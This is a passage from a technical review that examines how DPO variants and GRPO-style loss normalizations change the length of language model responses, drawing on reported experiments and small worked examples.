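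This counts against the idea that DPO amplifies every labelled preference to the same degree. But the two measurements are hard to compare, because length is a count with no upper limit and formatting is a yes-or-no property. Ferrara and colleagues also adjusted the formatting rate for answer length, which removes any formatting that came with longer answers.

### What the implicit reward shows on the policy's own answers

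Park and colleagues base their case for extrapolation on a trained model's implicit reward. Length had little or no correlation with implicit reward on the dataset's answers, but explained 30–46% of its variance on the trained policy's own answers. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward outside the training data, much as a PPO policy can exploit a reward model.

The lack of correlation on the dataset is expected, because DPO is a kind of logistic regression on the labels. If the implicit reward overrates long answers in the training pairs, later updates correct the error.

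The correlation on the policy's own answers is harder to interpret, because some of it would probably appear in any trained policy. At each position, the average log ratio over the tokens the policy might sample is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. This is never negative, so the summed log ratio tends to rise as the policy writes. *LaSeR* (2025) shows this in Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. In all 32 of the model's attempts at one competition mathematics problem, the sum grew with the number of tokens, and longer attempts tended to finish with higher totals.

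The implicit reward is also another way of writing the policy's probabilities, so anything that makes the policy wordier will also make the implicit reward favour wordy answers. The 30–46% figure is good evidence that this reward is inaccurate on the policy's own answers. It is weaker evidence that extrapolation made the answers longer, particularly since ordinary DPO never trains the policy on its own answers.

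### Training on pairs sorted by length

A more direct test is to change the lengths in the data while keeping the loss fixed. Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, a model fine-tuned on example answers, on each subset.

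The model trained on long chosen answers averaged 51.0% on five benchmarks, close to the 52.0% from the full dataset. The model trained on short chosen answers averaged 40.6% and scored only 6% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. When Lu and colleagues repeated the short-answer run with SamPO, their modified loss, the average rose to 49.7%. Both short-answer runs used the same data, so the loss must account for the difference.

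The paper attributes the collapse to underestimated rewards. But the shorter answer is always preferred in that subset, so exact optimization might also make answers extremely short. A very terse model would fail IFEval instructions such as writing more than 400 words. The benchmark scores show that DPO is sensitive to length differences between the answers in a pair, but not that it lengthens answers when the data is neutral on length.

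Training DPO only on pairs of equally long answers would be more informative. Such pairs contain no direct preference for length, and if both answers had the same log ratio per token, their implicit rewards would be equal. If answers still grew longer, the cause would have to be extrapolation or some preferred feature that takes more words, such as detail. None of the teams led by Park, Lu and Ferrara trained DPO on such pairs alone. The experiment would also require discarding a lot of data. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a set of 3,200 pairs in which only 223 had answers within ten words of each other in length. Of the rest, the chosen answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083.

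### Adding a length penalty: R-DPO

In the absence of that experiment, the remedies provide indirect evidence. Park and colleagues proposed R-DPO, which puts a cost of α per token into the objective:

maximize E[ r(x,y) − α|y| ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The exact solution is now proportional to π_ref · exp((r − α|y|)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π/π_ref) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

and the loss becomes −log σ( Δ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

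In the earlier example, setting α = 0.01 adds 1.0 inside the sigmoid when the 200-token answer is the chosen one, which lowers the pair's weight from 0.38 to 0.18. When the 100-token answer is chosen, the weight rises from 0.62 to 0.82. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer answer was chosen and more from pairs in which it was rejected.

R-DPO kept answers much closer to the starting model's length on HH and TL;DR. At the same β, its win rates were slightly higher than DPO's on HH and slightly lower on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also compared runs that produced answers of similar length, pairing R-DPO at a low β with DPO at β = 0.5. In that comparison, R-DPO outperformed DPO by nearly 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR.

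These results show that developers can control the growth in length, but they are weak evidence about its cause, because a large enough penalty will shorten answers whatever made them long. Penalizing length can also hurt performance. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training the Ling models, found that plain DPO outperformed a length-regularized version, especially on mathematics and coding, where good answers may need to be long.

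### Equalizing the number of tokens: SamPO and averaging

Changing the sum itself is a better test of whether the sum is responsible. SamPO, a method from Lu and colleagues, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as there are in the shorter one, and adds up the log ratios of only those tokens. In the example, both answers would contribute 100 tokens and have an implicit reward of 0.5, so Δ would be zero.

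Another option is to average. Lu and colleagues tried dividing each answer's sum by its length, then multiplying both results by the pair's mean length, which keeps the rewards on roughly their usual scale.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) goes further. Its reward is (β/|y|) · log π(y|x), the average log-probability per token scaled by β, with no reference model. It also requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a fixed margin. Meng and colleagues argue that long sequences have low total log-probabilities, so a summed reward forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long chosen answers. They report that SimPO produced longer and worse answers without the division by length. Their argument applies less well to DPO, which subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Because the reference log-probability is also low for long answers, much of the effect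 cancels.

Lu and colleagues compared these methods on four tasks. Each cell below gives the mean answer length in tokens, then a win rate judged by GPT-4. For the Tulu and Llama models, the opponent is GPT-4 and the win rate is corrected for length. For HH and TL;DR, which used Pythia 2.8B, the opponent is the starting model.

| | Tulu2-13B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
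| Before training | 262, 10.0% | 421, 22.9% | – | – |
| DPO | 372, 15.0% | 422, 23.2% | 250, 74.5% | 54, 61.0% |
| R-DPO | 250, 13.4% | 377, 27.4% | 246, 69.0% | 47, 58.1% |
| SamPO | 339, 17.6% | 375, 32.0% | 113, 82.8% | 70, 65.7% |
| Rescaled average | 283, 14.5% | – | – | – |
| SimPO | 336, 7.8% | 375, 31.3% | 15, 78.9% | 32, 33.3% |

The Tulu column has the best evidence that DPO's sum over tokens lengthens responses. DPO added 110 tokens there, while the rescaled average added only 21 with the same data and reference model. By the definition used for PPO and GRPO, most of DPO's growth would count as optimizer-driven. But SamPO also equalizes the token counts, and it still added 77 tokens. If unequal counts caused the growth, averaging and SamPO should have removed about the same amount of it.

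The other columns are also inconsistent. SamPO more than halved DPO's answer length on HH but produced longer answers than DPO on TL;DR. DPO did not lengthen Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, perhaps because the model's developers had already trained it with both RLHF and DPO. SimPO's HH answers averaged 15 tokens, and Lu and colleagues describe many of them as too simple to be informative.

SimPO does not always shorten answers either. Meng and colleagues found that it lengthened Gemma-2-9B-it's answers from 1,571 to 1,833 characters, while the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO and DPO both shortened answers slightly, from 1,899 characters to 1,825 and 1,837 respectively, and SimPO had the higher win rate, 44.7% to DPO's 40.3%. On a Mistral-7B base model, the win rates were 15.1% for DPO, 17.4% for R-DPO and 21.5% for SimPO.

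*Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) reports no verbosity problem even though its loss sums over tokens without averaging, and it presents this as a challenge to SimPO's explanation. However, its method also trains on a third, "gold" answer to each prompt, so the sum is not its only difference from SimPO.

Developers still average the log ratio over an answer's tokens instead of summing it. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small model, describes a DPO loss that does this with β = 5. According to the report, dividing by length removes the bias that arises when two answers differ in length.

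Averaging removes the difference in the example, but it also changes which policy minimizes the loss. Take two equally good answers of 100 and 200 tokens. Under DPO, the best fit gives them the same total log ratio, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Under averaging, the best fit gives them the same log ratio per token. If that ratio is 0.05, the short answer becomes about 150 times as likely as before and the long one about 22,000 times. If it is −0.05, their probabilities fall by those same factors. Averaging can therefore introduce its own length bias, which favors long answers when the log ratio is positive and short answers when it is negative. This may partly explain why length-normalized losses have such varied effects.

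### Correcting for the annotators' preference

Ferrara and colleagues provide a test of the explanation based on labels. Their method, BA-DPO, keeps DPO's sum but adds a learned constant θ to Δ when the chosen answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the rejected one, and subtracts θ when the rejected answer is longer by the same ratio. During training, θ comes to account for the annotators' general preference for long answers, so the policy doesn't have to account for as much of it.

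| Mean length (tokens) | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all annotators | 341 | 344 |

In recent work, DPO still makes answers longer, but the increase of 22–33% is much smaller than the doubling that Park and colleagues saw. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase, which suggests that the annotators' preference causes a large part of it. The other half may have the same cause, since BA-DPO did not correct pairs with smaller length differences, and long answers may contain things that people have good reason to prefer.

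Ferrara and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from any set of votes whether the annotators share a bias toward long answers or the long answers really are better.

SamPO did not reduce length for either model, and the smaller model's responses averaged 36 tokens longer than with DPO. Unequal token counts do not seem to explain the growth in length on this dataset.

R-DPO reduced length the most, but after it the implicit reward predicted annotators' choices less well when the two answers differed greatly in length than when they did not. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as a reversed bias toward short answers. Both models still wrote slightly longer answers than before training, by 22 and 8 tokens. This suggests that a reward that favours short answers on the dataset can coexist with longer outputs, as the extrapolation theory predicts, though such small increases are weak evidence.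 Ferrara and colleagues do not report win rates for these runs but use scores from a reward model, which at 8B ranked the methods in order of answer length.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

Many developers run DPO several times, with new pairs that the latest model generates. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, also used the model to label the pairs. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored them with the model's own implicit reward, and paired the highest-scoring answer, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring, as rejected.

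The implicit reward is a sum over tokens that tends to rise with length on the policy's own answers. Here it determines the labels, so its length bias passes into the training data. In the first generated dataset, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, whereas the length differences were almost evenly balanced in UltraFeedback, the AI-rated data that Chen and colleagues started from. DPO on the generated data favours still longer answers, which supply the pairs for the next round. Each round also takes the previous policy as its reference, so the KL penalty no longer holds answers near their original length.

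Chen and colleagues broke this cycle by subtracting α|y| from the implicit reward before choosing the pairs. They set α so that chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same average length, which reduced the gap from 1,031 characters to −21. The DPO loss stayed the same. After one round of training with Zephyr, a 7B model, they measured the following on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training data | No penalty | Balanced on average | Twice that penalty |
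|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs only | 2,570 characters, 13.3% | 2,109 characters, 18.9% | 876 characters, 14.4% |
| Half generated, half original | 2,600 characters, 15.9% | 1,848 characters, 19.0% | 1,185 characters, 14.9% |

The percentages are length-controlled win rates. Balancing the data shortened answers by 18% in one case and 29% in the other, so the length gap in the labels caused a substantial part of the length. The balance holds only across the whole dataset, and individual pairs could still differ greatly in length.

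Repeated rounds of DPO do not always make responses longer. Lu and colleagues tested a form of iterative DPO that updates the reference model between rounds. Compared with ordinary DPO, it produced longer responses from the Tulu model (400 tokens versus 372) and longer TL;DR summaries (67 versus 54), but shorter responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (403 versus 422).

Another option is to penalize length inside the loss. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds R-DPO's length term in every round. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that, in iterative training, R-DPO and a length penalty on the reward both reduced length only to a limited extent. Its own method, which is designed to keep the mix of preferences in the generated data close to that in the original human data, reduced length more.

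## Does dividing the loss by response length make responses longer?

Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, makes incorrect responses longer because it divides each response's loss by its length. In DPO, however, averaging over a response's tokens was one of the proposed ways to reduce verbosity.

The evidence that dividing the loss by response length makes incorrect responses longer is stronger than the evidence that it makes responses longer overall. In simple examples, the division makes correct responses shorter and incorrect ones longer, and these changes can cancel out. The best-known experiment removed both the division and another factor from the loss, and that other factor can lengthen responses on its own.

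### Where the division enters

For each prompt x, GRPO samples G responses and maximizes

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ]

Here Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R) is the advantage of response i, ρᵢₜ is a token's probability ratio, and ε sets the width of the clipping band. The formula leaves out the KL penalty. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the gradient is

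(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/|yᵢ|) · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

An ordinary policy gradient uses Aᵢ in place of Aᵢ/|yᵢ|. Dividing by length gives each token in a 100-token response ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that dividing the loss by response length affects correct and incorrect responses differently. Correct responses have positive advantages, and the shorter ones are reinforced more per token, so the policy comes to favour shorter correct responses. It also comes to favour longer incorrect responses, because these have negative advantages and are penalised less per token as they get longer.

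The argument has spread widely. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of these algorithms, lists the lighter penalty on long incorrect responses among GRPO's distortions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) extends the argument, reasoning that GRPO should favour short responses if it trains only on correct ones and long responses if it trains only on incorrect ones. That paper tested the corrected loss to compare performance, not length.

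The corrected loss, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides the summed token losses by a constant, such as the maximum response length in tokens. It also no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

### The same division in PPO code

PPO's published objective sums over tokens and does not divide by response length. But Liu, Chen and colleagues checked the PPO code in five open-source projects and found that all of them divide by it, a practice older than GRPO. Three of these projects (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl) are general training libraries, and the other two (SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) are attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

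They suspect that dividing by response length came from pretraining. There, developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging the loss over a block divides it by a constant, which improves numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same averaging gives each token in a short response more weight than a token in a long one.

SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both reported that responses grew under PPO. These results are much weaker evidence that the growth doesn't depend on GRPO's loss if their PPO code also divided the loss by response length. The audit describes the code as it stood in March 2025. It doesn't show that the division caused the growth in those projects, because Liu, Chen and colleagues did not rerun them without the division.

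### Testing the argument on four responses

By this argument, the lengths of correct and incorrect responses should change in opposite directions, so we can't tell from it how the mean length changes. We can work that out with a small invented example, though none of the papers contains this calculation.

Suppose a group has two correct responses, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two incorrect ones of the same lengths. The advantages are then +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the incorrect ones. Suppose also that each response is a separate option with its own adjustable probability, starting at 25%. To first order, a gradient step changes each probability by a percentage proportional to the response's weight, A/|y|, minus the average weight in the group. We assume a step size at which a weight of 0.01 gives a 3% relative change.

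| Response | Advantage | Weight per token | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 | 25.75% |
| Correct, 300 tokens | +1 | +0.0033 | 25.25% |
| Incorrect, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 | 24.25% |
| Incorrect, 300 tokens | −1 | −0.0033 | 24.75% |

As predicted, the mean length of correct responses falls from 200 tokens to 199, and that of incorrect responses rises from 200 to 201. The mean over all four responses, however, stays at 200.

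This happens because a response's effect on mean length depends on its length times its weight. The length cancels, since |y| · A/|y| = A, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. For equally likely responses, only the correction for the average weight remains:

change in mean length ∝ −(mean length) · Σᵢ Aᵢ/|yᵢ|

Mean length therefore rises only if the weights in the group add up to a negative number.

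In practice, incorrect responses are often longer. Suppose the correct responses have 100 and 200 tokens and the incorrect ones 200 and 400. The weights now add up to +0.0075, and the same step reduces the mean from 225 tokens to 223.7 because probability moves from the long incorrect responses to the short correct ones. Incorrect responses still get slightly longer, from 300 to 300.4 tokens on average. A loss that gives every token the same weight, scaled to the same average strength, would also shorten the overall mean by 1.3 tokens, so in this example the division adds nothing to the change in overall length.

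The division lengthens responses if the incorrect ones vary more in length than the correct ones. Suppose two correct responses have 200 tokens each, and two incorrect ones have 100 and 300. Correct and incorrect responses have the same average length, so equal token weights would leave the mean at 200. With the division, the mean rises to 200.5, because the short incorrect response gets three times the penalty per token of the long one. This could happen in real training if a model's failures include both hasty guesses and long, confused attempts. If the correct responses vary more, the division lowers the mean length instead.

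More generally, dividing the loss by response length makes mean length change in proportion to −E|y| · Cov(1/|y|, R) instead of Cov(|y|, R), the covariance rule without the division. The two expressions usually have the same sign, but not always, as the last example shows.

The biggest simplification here is treating responses as separate options. Real responses share tokens, and one set of network parameters produces all of them. If a short correct response and a long incorrect one begin with the same words, dividing by length makes those words more likely overall, whereas with equal weights the two updates would cancel. Penalizing the end-of-sequence token after a wrong answer may also make the model less likely to stop after a right one.

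The result doesn't necessarily change when all positions share the decision to stop. Han and colleagues' count of decisions to continue and to stop treats every position alike. Weighting this count by 1/|y| gives a net pressure toward lengthening of −2 Σᵢ Aᵢ/|yᵢ|, which has the same sign as before. But neither calculation covers a model that learns to tell when an attempt is failing and keeps writing only then. Both also leave out clipping, repeated gradient steps on the same responses, and changes in the responses over many updates.

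### What happened when Liu and Chen's team removed the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model that had not been through reinforcement learning. They trained it on MATH, a set of about 12,000 high-school competition problems, and measured accuracy and response length on five mathematics benchmarks.

Response length rose at first under both losses, but later it grew much less under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. On the benchmarks, incorrect responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance.

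The early growth can't depend on either of the divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. The reward may cause it, for example if the base model solves more problems when it writes out more steps. It could also come from something the two runs shared, such as clipping.

Dr. GRPO also removed much of the length growth in the other comparison, which used Llama-3.2-3B. Liu, Chen and colleagues had first trained that model on extra mathematical text because reinforcement learning barely improved the original version.

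These experiments are good evidence that the loss affects length, because each pair of runs had the same starting model, questions and scorer. The result for incorrect responses also matches the argument's prediction. However, changes in the average length of incorrect responses during training are hard to interpret. As a model improves, the questions it still fails are harder, and harder questions tend to get longer responses. The average can therefore rise even if the model answers every question at the same length as before. This is less of a problem when comparing two models with similar accuracy.

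### Dr. GRPO also removes the standard deviation

The length division may not explain all of the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation can also affect length, for example by changing how much each question contributes to the gradient. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives this contribution for large groups. If the model solves a question with probability p, the contribution is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and to p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO.

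By these formulas, a question that the model solves 5% of the time counts 44% as much as one that it solves half the time under GRPO, but only 19% as much under Dr. GRPO. If long attempts at hard questions succeed more often than short ones, GRPO will lengthen responses more than Dr. GRPO does, even if both methods treat length identically.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation separately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without this division on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The reward was 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and another 0.9 for a correct one. Responses lengthened faster and stayed longer with the division, and a Llama model showed a similar effect.

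A run that used only the negative advantages reproduced the growth in response length, while a run that used only the positive ones behaved like training without dividing by the standard deviation. Early on, the model solves almost no puzzles, so nearly all rewards are 0 or 0.1. The standard deviation of such a group is at most about 0.05, and dividing by it makes the advantages at least about 20 times as large. The larger penalties reduce the probability of every token in the low-scoring responses, including the end-of-sequence token that normally follows the answer. Once that token becomes unlikely enough, the model keeps writing after it has answered.

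The extra tokens in this experiment were not useful reasoning. At the end of training, the 1.5B model's average accuracy was 60% with the standard deviation and 85% without it.

The effect was probably smaller in Liu and Chen's experiments. Their rewards were 0 and 1, so the standard deviation could be as large as 0.5, and dividing by it might only double the advantages. Still, given the Countdown result, we can't attribute all of the difference in length in the Dr. GRPO comparison to dividing the loss by response length.

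Dr. GRPO also changes the size of the gradient. Suppose the constant is a limit of 3,000 tokens and a typical response has 500. Dividing by the constant instead of the response's length then makes its gradient one-sixth as large. If the model learned more slowly as a result, its responses would also lengthen more slowly. This is unlikely to be the main reason responses lengthen less with Dr. GRPO, because it reached similar performance, and common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient.

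### Later measurements

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares the original GRPO loss with one that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Both losses keep the division by the standard deviation, so it is not a confounder. Dividing by the group's total is not quite the same as dividing by a constant, but it still gives every token in the group equal weight.

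Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the original loss was unstable, and the model's incorrect responses became much longer than its correct ones. Nohara and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss did too little to suppress long incorrect responses. Training with the same loss was stable on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a reasoning model's long responses.

They attribute the contrast to how much lengths vary among responses to the same prompt. During the first ten training steps, the standard deviation of length within a prompt was 110% of the mean for the Qwen3 model and 45% for the distilled one. This fits the arithmetic, since if all responses to a prompt were equally long, dividing by length would be dividing by a constant. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The result also concerns the length gap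 between correct and incorrect responses, which can widen without raising the overall mean.

*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. The method adds a small network to make the responses sampled during training more varied, then removes it after training. The paper takes a GRPO model after 100 training steps as its baseline and compares later GRPO and R²PO models with it on the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

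| Mean length (tokens) | Reference model | Later GRPO model | R²PO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 212 | 212 | 204 |
| Incorrect answers | 281 | 295 | 282 |

Incorrect answers grew by an average of 14 tokens, or 5%, under GRPO, while correct answers stayed the same length. The increase fits the argument about long incorrect responses, but the sample is tiny. Wang, Xu and colleagues report GSM8K accuracies of 81% and 89% for their two GRPO-trained models, so the later average probably covers only 10 to 20 incorrect answers. With 20, one answer running 280 tokens longer would account for the entire increase. Even a real increase of this size would raise the mean length of all answers by only about three tokens at 81% accuracy.

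The R²PO model's incorrect answers were no longer than the reference model's, although R²PO's loss also divides by response length. The presence of this division therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two later models.

Liu, Yin and colleagues go further, saying that the length bias has little effect on GRPO because the gradient contributions of correct and incorrect responses generally balance. They don't measure this, but the balance follows partly from arithmetic. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that averaging within each response gives the correct and incorrect responses in a group equal total weight. If two of eight responses are correct, the advantages of the correct responses sum to about 3.46 and those of the incorrect responses to about −3.46.

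Dividing the loss by response length can raise the mean length even when the totals are equal, as it did in the example where only the incorrect responses varied in length. Clipping can also make the totals unequal after the first gradient step. Liu, Yin and colleagues think this is why the bias matters more in GSPO, which clips whole responses and in practice removes more incorrect ones than correct ones.

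### Question difficulty

Most sampled responses to a hard question are wrong, so several papers infer that the division should lengthen responses on hard questions and shorten them on easy ones. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems. They sorted the problems by the model's success rate over eight attempts. About 40% were hard (25% or less) and about 35% were easy (at least 75%).

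Training only on hard problems made responses much longer but barely improved accuracy, while training only on easy problems shortened responses and improved accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attribute these results to dividing the loss by response length, and predict that the pressure toward longer responses will last until the model gets most of its attempts right.

However, the number of incorrect responses can't produce this effect by itself in GRPO. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of the seven incorrect ones gets −0.38. The one large push toward shorter correct responses offsets the seven small pushes toward longer incorrect ones. If length is unrelated to correctness, the weights A/|y| average to zero at any success rate. Difficulty must therefore affect length in some other way, such as by changing which responses tend to be correct or how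 much the lengths of incorrect responses vary.

The geometry experiment doesn't show whether the division made responses longer, because Xiao and colleagues changed the data but not the loss. Another possible cause is that longer reasoning helps solve hard problems. Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt this, since adding rewards for longer or shorter correct responses changed length a great deal but accuracy only slightly. But that result covers the whole geometry dataset, so longer reasoning could still help on the hard problems. Running GRPO and a constant-normalized loss on the same hard problems would show how much the division contributes.

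Dividing the loss by response length doesn't make responses longer in every setting. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL with ordinary GRPO, accuracy improved noticeably but the model did not develop longer reasoning. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a model from the same family with GRPO on different data, and its responses did get longer. Both teams used a loss that divides by response length, so the division alone can't explain why only one of them saw responses get longer.

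If the model never solves a question, GRPO gives every response to it an advantage of zero, so dividing by length has no effect. PPO can give all of these responses negative advantages, and dividing by length then pushes the model toward longer incorrect responses, with no correct responses to offset that push.

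## How do other ways of averaging the loss change response length?

The averaging rule alone does not determine whether responses get longer or shorter. GRPO and GSPO both give each token the weight 1/|y|, where |y| is the response length, but when Liu, Yin and colleagues at Meituan compared them, GRPO lengthened responses and GSPO shortened them. The rule's effect also depends on clipping, the reward, and how the lengths of correct and incorrect responses differ.

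### Three averages on one group

GRPO's original loss is a sequence-mean, because it averages within each response first. DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a token-mean instead. It adds up the token losses of all responses in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO divides the same sum by a constant. With ℓᵢₜ for the loss of token t in response i, the three are

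- sequence-mean: (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ
- token-mean: (1/Σᵢ|yᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ
- constant: (1/(G·C)) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

The table uses a group of two correct and two incorrect responses, with C set to 500 tokens. Each cell gives the weight of one token, then the total weight of the response.

| Response | Advantage | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | 0.25%, 25% | 0.11%, 11% | 0.05%, 5% |
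| Correct, 200 tokens | +1 | 0.125%, 25% | 0.11%, 22% | 0.05%, 10% |
| Incorrect, 200 tokens | −1 | 0.125%, 25% | 0.11%, 22% | 0.05%, 10% |
| Incorrect, 400 tokens | −1 | 0.0625%, 25% | 0.11%, 44% | 0.05%, 20% |

Sequence-mean keeps the advantages balanced, with 50% of the weight on correct responses and 50% on incorrect ones. Token-mean puts 67% on the incorrect responses and 33% on the correct ones, because the incorrect responses contain twice as many tokens. Constant normalization gives the same two-to-one ratio.

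Within one group, token-mean and constant normalization differ only in the size of the update. Across prompts, they can also weight tokens differently, depending on which token count the code divides by. Dividing by each group's own count gives every prompt the same total weight, so a token counts for less when the responses to its prompt are long. Dividing by the whole batch's count weights every token in the batch equally, as a constant does.

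When all tokens have equal weight, long responses contribute more terms to the gradient and therefore more noise. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff that lowers bias but raises gradient variance.

### Three meanings of "length bias"

Papers use "length bias" for at least three things, and some apparent disagreements come from the wording.

If "bias" means unequal token weights, sequence-mean is biased and token-mean is not. But anyone who thinks each response should count equally could object that token-mean weights responses unequally, and *Balanced Aggregation* criticizes token-mean on similar grounds.

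The gradient can also be biased, meaning that the expected update no longer points in the direction that raises mean reward fastest. The ordinary policy gradient weights every token by the response's full advantage, so constant normalization is unbiased on the first step after sampling, provided the advantages aren't divided by their standard deviation. Token-mean comes close, but its divisor depends on the sampled lengths, so groups that happen to contain long responses get smaller updates. Sequence-mean is biased in general.

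It can also mean that response length drifts during training by more or less than the reward justifies, and only this drift is optimizer-driven length change. Unequal token weights need not cause it, since their effects on correct and incorrect responses can cancel. Length can also change when token weights are equal, because the reward may favour long or short responses.

When responses get longer but accuracy does not improve, the problem can be misdiagnosed because either the reward or the optimizer could be the cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends Dr. GRPO for this symptom. Dr. GRPO is reasonable to try, but it would not fix a reward that favors longer responses.

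Sequence-mean averaging can also push a model toward shorter responses. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) applies GRPO to a model that lists the objects in crowded images. A good response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Under sequence-mean, each token of the short response has ten times the weight. *Falcon Perception-HD* argues that this pushes the model toward listing fewer objects, because shorter responses are more likely to have positive advantages at the start of training. It therefore divides the loss by Dr. GRPO's constant instead of by response length. If shorter responses do score better early on, the reward also favours them, so changing the divisor removes only part of the pressure toward short responses.

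### Why responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO

GSPO, short for Group Sequence Policy Optimization, computes its single ratio for each response as

s(y) = exp( (1/|y|) Σₜ log ρₜ )

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO averages s(y) · A over the responses, with no visible division by length. Differentiating s(y), however, brings down the 1/|y| from the exponent:

∇s(y) = s(y) · (1/|y|) · ∇ log π(y|x)

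When all the ratios are 1, this loss has the same gradient as GRPO's original loss, so the two can differ only on later steps, after the policy has changed from the one that generated the responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts and split each batch into mini-batches of 16, so most updates used responses from a slightly older policy.

Both runs trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on ViRL39K, a mixture of mathematics, science, chart and social science questions with images. Besides the length penalty, the reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the right format.

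Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to clipping. GRPO drops individual tokens from the gradient, while GSPO drops every token of a response once its ratio s(y) moves too far in the direction the advantage favours. In these experiments, a correct response was dropped when s(y) rose above 1.0025, and an incorrect one when it fell below 0.998. These limits follow DAPO's practice of leaving more room above 1 than below it, so incorrect responses would be dropped more often. The remaining gradient would come mostly from correct responses, and among those the division by length favours short ones.

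Suppose, to simplify, that a group has correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens and incorrect ones of the same lengths, all equally likely. With all four in the loss, the division leaves mean length at 200, as in the earlier example. If clipping removes both incorrect responses, the same step lowers the mean to 199.5. With equal token weights, the mean would stay at 200 even after clipping. In this case, responses get shorter only when clipping and the division are combined.

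The explanation fits the fact that the losses start with the same gradient, but Liu, Yin and colleagues argue for it from the formulas and don't report how many correct and incorrect responses GSPO clipped. A GSPO run with clipping bounds equally far above and below 1 would test it. Separately, the GRPO run's growth in length may not be typical. Their paper lists only one pair of clipping bounds, about a hundred times narrower than the 0.2 and 0.28 that *Balanced Aggregation* uses with token ratios. If the GRPO run used these narrow bounds too, it clipped far more tokens than GRPO normally does, because a single token's ratio varies much more than an average over hundreds of tokens.

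### Multiplying the length back in

Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO) corrects GSPO's length bias by multiplying each response's term in the objective by its length, |y|. This cancels the 1/|y| in the gradient, so all tokens have the same weight apart from the factor s(y), which stays close to 1. LUSPO does not change the clipping rule.

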